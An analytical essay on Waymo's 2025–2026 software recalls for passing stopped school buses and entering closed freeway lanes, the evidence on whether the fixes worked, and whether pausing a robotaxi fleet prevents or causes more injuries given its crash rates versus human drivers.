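Cruise also stopped its driverless cars everywhere in October 2023, but only after California had suspended its permits. Uber and Zoox are better examples of companies stopping on their own initiative, though news of a death left Uber little choice.

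### Does the word "recall" mislead?

In February 2023, Tesla recalled the driver-assistance software on about 363,000 cars and fixed it with a wireless update. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that calling such an update a "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The complaint is understandable, since no owner had to bring in a car.

NHTSA had already told Tesla in October 2021 that a manufacturer must file a recall if a software update fixes a safety defect, even if the update is wireless. Otherwise a company could fix a dangerous fault without leaving a public record. That record matters even more for robotaxis, because the company owns the cars and nobody outside it would notice a new software version.

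The word "recall" gives people a wrong idea of what happens to the cars. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* explained, citing ABC News, that the school-bus recall would not take the cars off the road. NHTSA's form has a separate line for warning people not to drive a vehicle, since a recall doesn't imply one.

The "huge" in that headline is also misleading, because the number of cars in a robotaxi recall is often just the size of the fleet. In an ordinary recall, the number can give some idea of how far a bad part has spread. Waymo's two November 2026 recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, and a recall for a trivial fault in the same software would have covered just as many. The number shows how widely the cars share the software and has little to do with how dangerous the fault is.

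But the usual correction, that these recalls are only software updates, is also misleading. Electrek reported that Waymo was handling its flood recall entirely through a wireless update, like a smartphone patch. Waymo was in fact still developing the permanent remedy and was relying on weather limits and map changes to protect the cars. Hogan likewise wrote that a software update would handle the November recalls, so the taxis "aren't going anywhere". But one of the two recalls had no software remedy yet, and Waymo had just taken the whole fleet off the freeways.

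Waymo told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Frequent recalls can be a sign that a company reports its faults properly, but a recall can be standard even when the fault behind it is serious. The fault behind the November recalls had led California to call Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard.

On balance, the case for keeping the legal term is stronger, mainly because of the record that comes with it. In NHTSA's copy of the construction-zone report dated June 17, Waymo described the repair only as software improvements and additional operational protocols. In the amended version of July 2, Waymo added that cars would slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered one. It also gave the update's start and end dates. Without a duty to report, Waymo would have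 had little reason to publish any of this.

Parts of the recall procedure still fit robotaxis badly. NHTSA reminded Waymo in its letter about the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that a recall requires eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The first is due after the quarter in which the company notifies its purchasers. Waymo owns all the cars and has no purchasers to notify, so it isn't obvious when that schedule would begin.

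A plain statement of where the cars are still driving and whether they have the repair would help the public more than a new word. For the two November recalls, one sentence would have been enough: every car had the hand-signal update, the closed-lane repair didn't exist yet, and the cars would stay off freeways until it did.

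## Whether the fix holds: school buses and closed freeway lanes

Self-driving cars can repeat a mistake even after the company has updated every car to fix it. Waymo finished updating its fleet for stopped school buses in November 2025, and a year later NHTSA was asking whether the update had worked. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in June 2026 with new software for construction zones, and by October they were driving into closed lanes again.

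### The August 2025 release

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars out of the way of buses and other vehicles the company wants to prioritize. For example, a waiting car should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. These features predate the August 20, 2025 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, even though a bus letting children off isn't waiting to move. The car then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out, according to Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA.

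This can happen without any change to the rule about giving way. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car moves off whenever its software estimates more than a 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old software estimates 20% beside a typical stopped school bus and the new software estimates 60%, a car that used to wait will now go. The new predictions may still be more accurate for city buses, so an engineer who checked only average accuracy could see an improvement.

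On September 22, in the first event Waymo later linked to this fault, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo also linked 12 citations to the fault, but school districts recorded more violations. Austin's district listed 19 violations in a letter to NHTSA, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools reported six more between May and November 11, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

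Some of the difference between 12 and 25 may be violations that did not lead to a citation. The dates are harder to explain, because Waymo said the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which it installed widely in mid-September. If Atlanta's count begins with an event in May, at least one car passed a bus for some other reason. Repairing the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented that.

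### Violations after the November update

The update that Waymo installed between November 5 and 17 stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. It also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Adding them was sensible, but if violations later fell, the drop alone wouldn't be enough to tell which change had caused it.

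BGR reported that Austin's school district counted at least five violations after Waymo told it of a fix. The count is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the district's letter dates from November and some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update.

The December violations are harder to dismiss. By December 19, cameras on Austin's buses had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026). Children were visible in seven of the videos. In the latest video, a Waymo car slowed but didn't stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

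That is about three new violations in the four weeks after November 20, when the cars had been averaging 1.5 a week in Austin. Allowing for Thanksgiving, the old rate would have produced about five. If violations occur independently, the chance of seeing three or fewer when the average is five is

e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6) ≈ 27%

So the December count is consistent with either a real improvement or none, but it rules out a complete fix for the cars' trouble with school buses.

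Waymo was much more confident. On December 5 it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). The district had asked it to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Waymo refused because it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Complying would have suspended its service for more than eight hours every school day, so the company had a reason to resist. But the count of violations couldn't yet show that the fix was sufficient.

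Waymo and the district also collected data together on the buses' light patterns. The fault in the recall report did not involve reading lights, so this work may mean Waymo suspected that poor recognition of the lights caused some of the remaining violations.

At least one later violation, in Austin on January 12, 2026, seems to have happened because the remote assistant gave the mistaken answer that Koopman blames. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, said in March that it was investigating a January incident, very likely the same one, in which Waymo cars passed a stopped bus, Geo News reported.

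If Koopman is right, the November software could have worked as Waymo intended and the car would still have broken the law. Waymo would then need a different fix, such as training its staff better or changing the software so that one mistaken answer from them can't let a car proceed while its cameras show a stop arm.

### NHTSA's query into the remedy

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

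That is weaker evidence against the remedy than it sounds, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks, at roughly 2 million miles a week. About 35 weeks of school followed the remedy, and the fleet grew during that time. If it averaged 3 million miles a week, it drove 105 million miles after the remedy, compared with 18 million before. With no improvement, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the remedy. If the true share was 60%, the rate per mile fell by about three-quarters.

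This estimate is rough, partly because some of the earlier incidents may predate the August release. A fall of three-quarters would still be disappointing for a recall, which is meant to remove the defect. NHTSA is right to investigate, even though a majority of incidents after the remedy doesn't mean that the remedy did nothing.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is fairly strong evidence of improvement, because Austin's old rate would have produced about 30 violations in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the start of the query. But the improvement may have come from software that Waymo released after the recall. In that case, the recall remedy would have been inadequate even if the cars are safe around buses now.

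### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo has tried several measures to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

| Measure | Events that followed |
|---|---|
| April 2026: freeway restrictions until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures | Seven cars in the Bay Area on May 18 |
| May 19: new freeway restrictions, then new software from June 16 | Eight events between October 1 and November 6 |
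| November 6: a narrower operating scope | Three events on November 9 |

The six errors in Phoenix that April happened at planned roadworks, and a company can prevent many errors like these by adding the closures to its maps. But the Bay Area cars were already on the freeway when they drove between the cones, so better information about ramp closures might not have stopped them.

The June remedy was much broader. In the amended report that NHTSA published, Waymo said the new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. Waymo also improved how it identified planned roadworks. If a car still entered a construction zone, the software would slow it down and respond better to emergency vehicles.

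One passenger's account suggests why those last two changes were needed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade said the car sped up when there were flashing lights and police ahead. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

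The June 17 version of Waymo's report describes the remedy as still to come, although Waymo had begun installing the software on June 16. Waymo probably wrote that text for its original report, which NHTSA dates June 12. It began returning to the freeways on June 25, four days before the last car received the software. Presumably it sent the updated cars first, though it doesn't say so.

Rivers reported that the recall filed in November, number 26E086, lists eight closed-lane events from October 1 to November 6 and three on November 9. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo had narrowed its operating scope only three days before the November 9 events to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures.

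These accounts don't explain why the count starts on October 1. If that was simply the first event after the cars returned, they had run the June software for 14 weeks without one. In April and May, the cars had entered closed lanes on three days in just over five weeks, or roughly once a fortnight. At that rate, the probability of 14 weeks without an event would be e^(−7), or about one in 1,000. The June software would then look like a real improvement that something later undid, perhaps a new release, more roadworks or the extension of Waymo's freeway service to Austin in September. This reasoning fails if the recall left out earlier events.

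### Three cars near Burlingame

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. It gives no date, but these are almost certainly the three events of November 9, since the number matches and the DMV banned the cars from the state's freeways two days later. Engadget wrote that the cars entered on "separate occasions", which fits if they reached the same closure at different times.

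If all three cars entered the same closure, rather than three separate ones, the new restriction may have missed only one set of roadworks, with the software repeating its error as each car arrived. It would also mean that nothing kept the other cars away after the first one's mistake. The time Waymo had to warn them is unknown. In an hour, the company could have blocked that stretch of road on its map, but if it had only two minutes, only an automatic warning from one car to the others would have helped.

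Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 24 times in the two sets of events, with no collisions or injuries. Even if all 24 entries were independent, this would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 12% per entry, at 95% confidence. Several cars entered on the same day in similar conditions, so the uncertainty is larger.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The DMV also cited the Waymo car that tried to pass a Highway Patrol car weaving across Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Police use this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, to let workers clear debris ahead, for example. Rivers reported that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

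Rivers dates this event to the day after the construction-zone entries, which would be November 10. CBS News says only that it happened earlier in November, so the exact date is uncertain. If Rivers is right, it happened too late to be one of the 11 events in the recall.

A traffic break has no cones, signs or fixed location, so a map of planned closures won't show it. Only the police car's driving indicates that the road is closed. Software that treats the police car as just another slow vehicle will look for a way around it, which is normally the right response to a slow vehicle.

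Waymo had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles in June, but it said the improvement applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen miles from any roadworks, so if Waymo's description is exact, the improvement may never have been active on Interstate 280. When a repair falls short, it is often because engineers fixed the situation in which they found the fault, and the same weakness remains in situations that the software classifies differently.

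That explanation doesn't work for Burlingame, where the cars met an active construction zone, the very thing the June software was supposed to handle.

### When two driving rules conflict

In both faults, a reasonable rule overrode a more important one. A car should avoid blocking a bus, but it is more important to wait while children are crossing. On the freeway, the cars sometimes entered construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

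The conflict at the school bus is easier to resolve. Waiting takes a little time and hardly ever hurts anybody, so engineers can give it strict priority without knowing exactly how likely a child is to appear. They can allow a few exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car on.

Strict priority is riskier on a freeway. Suppose the traffic ahead brakes suddenly and the lane beside the car is closed but looks empty. Let a collision cost 1,000, and let the chance of one be 10% if the car stays in its lane. Staying then has an expected cost of 100. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what the software charges for entering the closed lane:

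| Penalty for entering the closed lane | Choice | If the closed lane is empty | If people are working there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Enter | Probably the safer choice | Very dangerous |
| 500 | Stay and brake | An avoidable 10% risk of a crash | The right choice |

No single penalty is right in both situations. If engineers raise it, as the June remedy seems to have done in effect, the cars will enter closed lanes less often. But the software also has to estimate whether workers are behind the cones, perhaps around a bend or behind a parked truck. Slowing down early makes both choices less dangerous.

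This difference gives some reason to expect the school-bus repair to last longer than the freeway repair, but it doesn't help when the software misreads the bus's lights.

### Testing a release before the whole fleet has it

When an update breaks something that used to work, engineers call it a regression. To find regressions, they keep a library of recorded and simulated scenes, run each new release through all of them, and compare the results with the previous release's. If the old software waited for a school bus and the new software drives on, the release shouldn't go out until they know why.

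The August 2025 fault appeared when an older feature acted on predictions that Waymo had changed. A test of the predictions alone could miss such a fault, so engineers would have to run the complete software and check whether the car moved while the stop arm was out. Waymo hasn't said whether its tests included such scenes.

Even a good test can miss an occasional error. Suppose the new software drives past 3% of stopped school buses. If the library contains 20 such stops, the chance that the software passes every test is 0.97^20, or about 54%. With 100 stops, it falls to about 5%. The scenes also have to differ from one another, because 100 nearly identical stops test little more than one does.

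A staged release starts with a small part of the fleet to catch what the tests miss. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault came about a week after that.

The fault was probably too rare for a small group of cars to reveal it quickly. Waymo linked 12 citations to it over about seven weeks and 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had run the new software for four weeks, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles. The chance of no citation in that distance would have been e^(−0.4/1.2), or about 72%.

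Waymo could make a staged release more sensitive by logging every time one of its cars moves near a bus with its stop arm out, which happens more often than a citation. It could then compare updated cars with cars still running the old software on the same streets in the same week. This would be fairer than comparing November with December, because the weather, traffic and school timetable would be nearly identical for both groups.

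### What would prove that a remedy works

The easiest evidence to produce is a replay of the original events in which the old software fails and the new software passes. A company should have this before it releases the new software. But if engineers adjusted the software until it passed those recordings, passing them is weak evidence that it will handle the next bus correctly. Engineers need to keep some scenes out of the repair work and use them only for the final test.

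Results from the road take longer. If failures occur independently at an average rate r, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, so a clean record over n miles shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Engineers call this the rule of three. For the school-bus fault, with an old rate of one citation per 1.2 million miles, it gives these figures:

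| What Waymo wants to show | Miles without a citation | Time at 2 million miles a week | Time at 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 3.6 million | about 2 weeks | about 1 week |
| A tenfold improvement | 36 million | 18 weeks | 9 weeks |
| A hundredfold improvement | 360 million | about 3½ years | about 1¾ years |

Only weeks when school is in session count. A single new citation increases the required distance, and an important software change makes earlier miles less relevant. Waymo could therefore reasonably show a tenfold improvement within a school year, but a hundredfold improvement would be nearly impossible to show from citations alone.

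The number of stopped buses would be a better denominator than miles, since a car on the freeway meets none. Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars met before and after each update, and how often the cars moved too soon. Bus cameras offer an independent check on those figures in districts that have them, such as Austin. Without such figures, outsiders can't verify that the cars are better than human drivers around buses. Waymo told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, but that figure doesn't depend on whether they stopped for the bus on December 19.

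Closed freeway lanes have no equivalent of the bus camera, and Waymo can't build up a clean driverless record on freeways while its driverless cars are off them. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists at the wheel, but a specialist who sees cones ahead may take over before the software makes its mistake. Waymo would have to replay every such takeover and count it as a failure if the car would have entered the closed lane.

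It would also need a lot of closures. In October and early November, the cars entered closed lanes about 1.5 times a week. If the fleet was passing 1,000 closures a week (an invented figure, since Waymo hasn't published the real one), that was one error per 670 closures. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 2,000 error-free closures in a row to show any improvement, and 20,000 to show a tenfold one. Test drives at a few dozen familiar construction sites would provide far too few.

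## Whether stopping a fleet can cost more injuries than it prevents

When a robotaxi company stops its cars, most of its passengers still need to travel. Many will order a taxi with a human driver or take their own car. If the robotaxis crash less often than those drivers do, a pause may lead to more injuries than the fault would have caused. This is the best argument against broad pauses, but it depends on how often the robotaxis crash compared with human drivers and on how the passengers travel instead.

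### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The largest comparison comes from Waymo itself, which reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Waymo counts every injury crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. For crashes with a serious or fatal injury, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, or 95% fewer. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance.

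Waymo took the figures for human drivers from police records of passenger-car crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It raised the injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Waymo's researchers published a version of this comparison covering 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in 2025, and the company's safety page now applies the method to 271.3 million miles.

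An independent check came from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. They did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Waymo had added unreported crashes to the human side, but the IIHS team took minor crashes off Waymo's side. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. For injury crashes, the two sets of results look like this:

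| | Waymo's own comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| 95% interval | about 79% to 85% | 68% to 89% |
| Peer review | Method reviewed | Submitted to a journal |

The interval in Waymo's column reflects only chance variation in its roughly 182 injury crashes, and leaves out any uncertainty in the human rate, including error in the adjustments.

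The rates differ by more than a factor of two, but the percentages are almost the same. This agreement is a good reason to believe the result, since the two methods would probably err in different ways. They aren't fully independent, though, because both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo wrote.

Raw crash counts are a much poorer guide. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also had many more cars there in 2025. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California by November 19, 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Since Waymo runs by far the largest fleet, that share is very weak evidence of how safely its cars drive.

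### Doubts about the comparison

The two comparisons disagree most about Austin. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, while IIHS found 3% more crashes, but the IIHS figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The disagreement about San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes. Part of the gap arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS rates imply a reduction of about 76%, though that is based on five Waymo crashes.

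Most of the remaining gap comes from the estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times IIHS's 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the places where its cars drive. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the IIHS result. Waymo's benchmark fits its routes better, but the 90% figure for San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

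Empty cars also lower the injury rate of driverless cars, because they have nobody aboard to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars from all companies with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

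Waymo's cars also have fewer crashes of any kind, so this doesn't mean that 42% of their advantage disappears. The IIHS figures give a rough idea of how much the empty cars matter. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 empty ones. If all 64 crashes had injured people as often as those with occupied cars did, there would have been 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage would have shrunk from 75% to 66%. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anybody is aboard, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

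CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objected that the fair comparison is with newer human-driven cars, which have better driver assistance. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made that comparison using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of drivers in recent models, so the age of the cars made little difference. Waymo describes the study as still under peer review.

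The mixture of software releases matters more for decisions about pauses. A company that suspects a fault needs to know how safe the current release is, but Waymo's average covers years of driving, so a good long-term record can't rule out a serious new fault. At 4 million miles a week, the old rate would produce about 2.7 injury crashes in a new release's first full week. A release that was twice as dangerous would produce about five, but there is a 13% chance of five or more even if the rate hasn't changed.

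The record also covers only Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't release the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so Zoox can't yet use Waymo's record to argue against pausing its own cars.

### What a full pause would cost

Let M be the fleet's weekly mileage in millions, w its rate of injury crashes per million miles, and h the human rate. Let f be the number of miles that human drivers add during the pause, as a share of the miles the fleet stops driving. Then

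extra injury crashes per week = M × (f × h − w)

Suppose the fleet drives 6 million miles a week, and human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles while the fleet has 80% fewer, or 0.8 per million miles.

| Share of the fleet's miles that human drivers replace | Effect of the pause on injury crashes per week |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 19 more |
| 50% | about 7 more |
| 20% | no change |
| 0% | about 5 fewer |

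Nobody knows what share of a stopped fleet's miles human drivers would replace. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so if every rider switched to their own car, human drivers would replace only a little over half of the miles. If riders ordered human-driven taxis, the share would be higher, because those cars also drive empty between fares. Some riders would take the bus, walk or stay at home, which would lower the share. Teoh and colleagues write that robotaxis could lose some or all of their safety benefit if they greatly increase total driving.

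The answer also depends on how many injury crashes human drivers have. With the IIHS rates of 1.49 and 0.28, a pause with full replacement adds about 7 injury crashes a week instead of 19, even though the percentage reduction is nearly the same. Most of the 19 would be minor, but by Waymo's rates for serious injuries, about one a week would be serious or fatal. Similarly, Waymo estimated earlier in 2026 that its cars, at 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

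A pause also removes the danger from the fault itself. If the fault adds e injury crashes per million miles, the formula becomes

extra injury crashes per week = M × (f × h − w − e)

If human drivers replace all of the fleet's miles, the pause breaks even when e is 3.2. At that level, the fault would cause about 19 injury crashes a week and make the fleet five times as dangerous as before. If human drivers replace only half the miles, the break-even point falls to 1.2, or about seven injury crashes a week. None of the faults behind Waymo's recalls is known to have injured people at close to that rate.

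Waymo drove about 104 million miles in the six months before it finished fixing how its cars handled police hand signals, a fault with one known collision and no reported injuries. If it had stopped every car for those six months and human drivers had driven all those miles instead, there would have been about 126 more injury crashes by the IIHS rates, or 322 by Waymo's. Stopping the whole fleet would have been a bad choice even if the true figure were a tenth of either estimate.

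### Restricting only the dangerous roads

A narrower restriction gives up much less of the benefit. Suppose a fault causes six injury crashes a week across the fleet, and all of them happen on 5% of its miles. With the same 6 million miles a week and full replacement, the options compare as follows:

| Response | Injury crashes added by human driving | Injury crashes prevented by avoiding the fault | Net effect per week |
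|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every car | 19 | 6 | 13 more |
| Avoid exactly the dangerous 5% of miles | 1 | 6 | 5 fewer |
| Avoid 20% of miles but cover only half of the fault | 4 | 3 | 1 more |

In this example, the fault justifies a well-aimed restriction but not a full stop. The last row shows that a badly aimed restriction can also do slight harm. The general rule is to keep the cars away from any place or condition where the fault adds more than 3.2 injury crashes per million miles, such as the dangerous 5%, where it adds 20.

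California's freeway ban of November 2026 has roughly this form. Waymo kept serving surface streets, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. It is unknown how many injuries the ban causes, if any. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. So it can't use its record to show that taking its cars off freeways makes anyone less safe.

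### What an average can hide

A fleet that is much safer than human drivers on average can still be much more dangerous than they are in one situation. Suppose a fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, except in a situation that makes up 0.1% of its miles, where it has 40 per million, ten times the human rate. Its overall rate is about 0.84, which is too close to 0.8 to distinguish in practice.

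Waymo's trouble with school buses may be a real example. Koopman writes in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the available data suggest Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around stopped buses. He doesn't show the calculation there, and Waymo claims the opposite. The injury record can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't include the times a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

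The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. Waymo's figures suggest that people outside the car generally benefit. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The IIHS study is less clear about cyclists because it found only three crashes. Its 95% interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

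Neither source gives separate figures for children, road workers or firefighters. When California's regulator banned Waymo from freeways, it cited the danger in active construction zones where people and equipment were present. Road workers didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi, and it would be unfair to expose them to a new danger because passengers elsewhere are safer. But human drivers hit road workers too, and without a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars have made road workers worse off.

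This strongly supports restricting where the cars can drive, but only weakly supports stopping the whole fleet. If the cars are dangerous around roadworks, keeping them away protects the workers and keeps the benefits of using the cars elsewhere.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. It was driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran from behind a large SUV across the road in front of the Waymo. She reported minor injuries.

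Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting a pedestrian. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Santa Monica Next reported that critics called for Waymo's suspension.

Some simple physics helps to test the claim. For a car that brakes steadily,

(speed at impact)² = (speed before braking)² − 2 × (deceleration) × (braking distance)

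If both drivers brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, Waymo's figures imply that the software braked for about 12 feet and the human would have braked for about 4. At 17 mph, the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the software, which is easy to believe.

The comparison changes if the human was already driving more slowly. Suppose the attentive human needs one second to react. Waymo's figures then imply that the girl appeared about 29 feet ahead of the car and that the software began braking after about 0.7 seconds. If she appears at the same distance each time, the speeds at impact are roughly these:

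| Speed before she appears | Software | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | no impact | 8 mph |
| 12 mph | no impact | no impact |

The software does at least as well as the human driver in every row, so Waymo is right about reaction speed. A human driving at the legal limit would have hit the girl before touching the brakes. But a human who had slowed to 12 mph would have stopped in time, and so would the software at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left.

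Koopman objects that Waymo's model begins when the child appears, and so ignores whether the driver should already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby that morning, all of which were reasons for caution. NHTSA opened its investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

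Nobody knows how many human drivers would have slowed to 12 mph, so nobody can say whether the average driver passing that school would have done better. Whether Waymo's claim holds depends on which human driver the car is compared with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* distinguishes a driver who is always attentive from Koopman's stricter standard, a careful and competent driver who slows down when the surroundings call for it. Waymo's claim holds for an attentive driver going the same speed but probably fails for a careful one. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model that it described as a benchmark for careful and competent driving, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

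A regulator deciding whether to pause a fleet should compare it with the people who would actually drive in its place, including tired and distracted ones. The careful driver is the better standard for deciding whether the software needs repair, because a fixable weakness should be fixed even if most people would have hit her harder.

Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 500 feet adds only about eight seconds to a trip. Requiring this at drop-off time would have dealt with the main weakness critics identified, without suspending the service.

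### Too few deaths to compare

In an injury rate, a crash that bruises a wrist counts the same as one that kills someone, so comparing deaths separately would be valuable. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

Human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles, which also includes drivers who weren't at fault. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have been in about six. Dallas isn't among the places those miles cover, so the matching count for Waymo is two. If fatal crashes occur independently and Waymo's true rate equals the human one, the chance of two or fewer is

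e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2) ≈ 6%

That suggests fewer deaths but isn't firm evidence, and one more crash could change it. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Deaths are also too rare to guide a decision about a short pause. Human drivers covering 6 million miles a week would be in a fatal crash about once every seven or eight weeks, so a two-week pause would most likely cause no deaths. A fault that could send a car into a group of road workers might kill several people at once. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on such a fault before anyone is hurt, even when the average injury rate is very low.

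### Lost trust

A serious crash can also delay safer cars by damaging public trust. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Koopman thinks the first death clearly caused by a Waymo car could threaten the survival of the company and perhaps the whole industry. He argues that the public judges robotaxis crash by crash, so good statistics won't be enough.

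If he is right, a pause can prevent more injuries than the weekly calculation suggests. Suppose a fault, left alone, might cause a scandal that stops the fleet for a year. A four-week pause gives up 4 weeks of safer driving to protect 52, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the scandal by more than 4/52, or about 8 percentage points. If the fleet is growing, the threshold is lower, because a year-long stop would lose more driving per week than the pause.

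Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, warned against overreacting to a single viral video or isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reported. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

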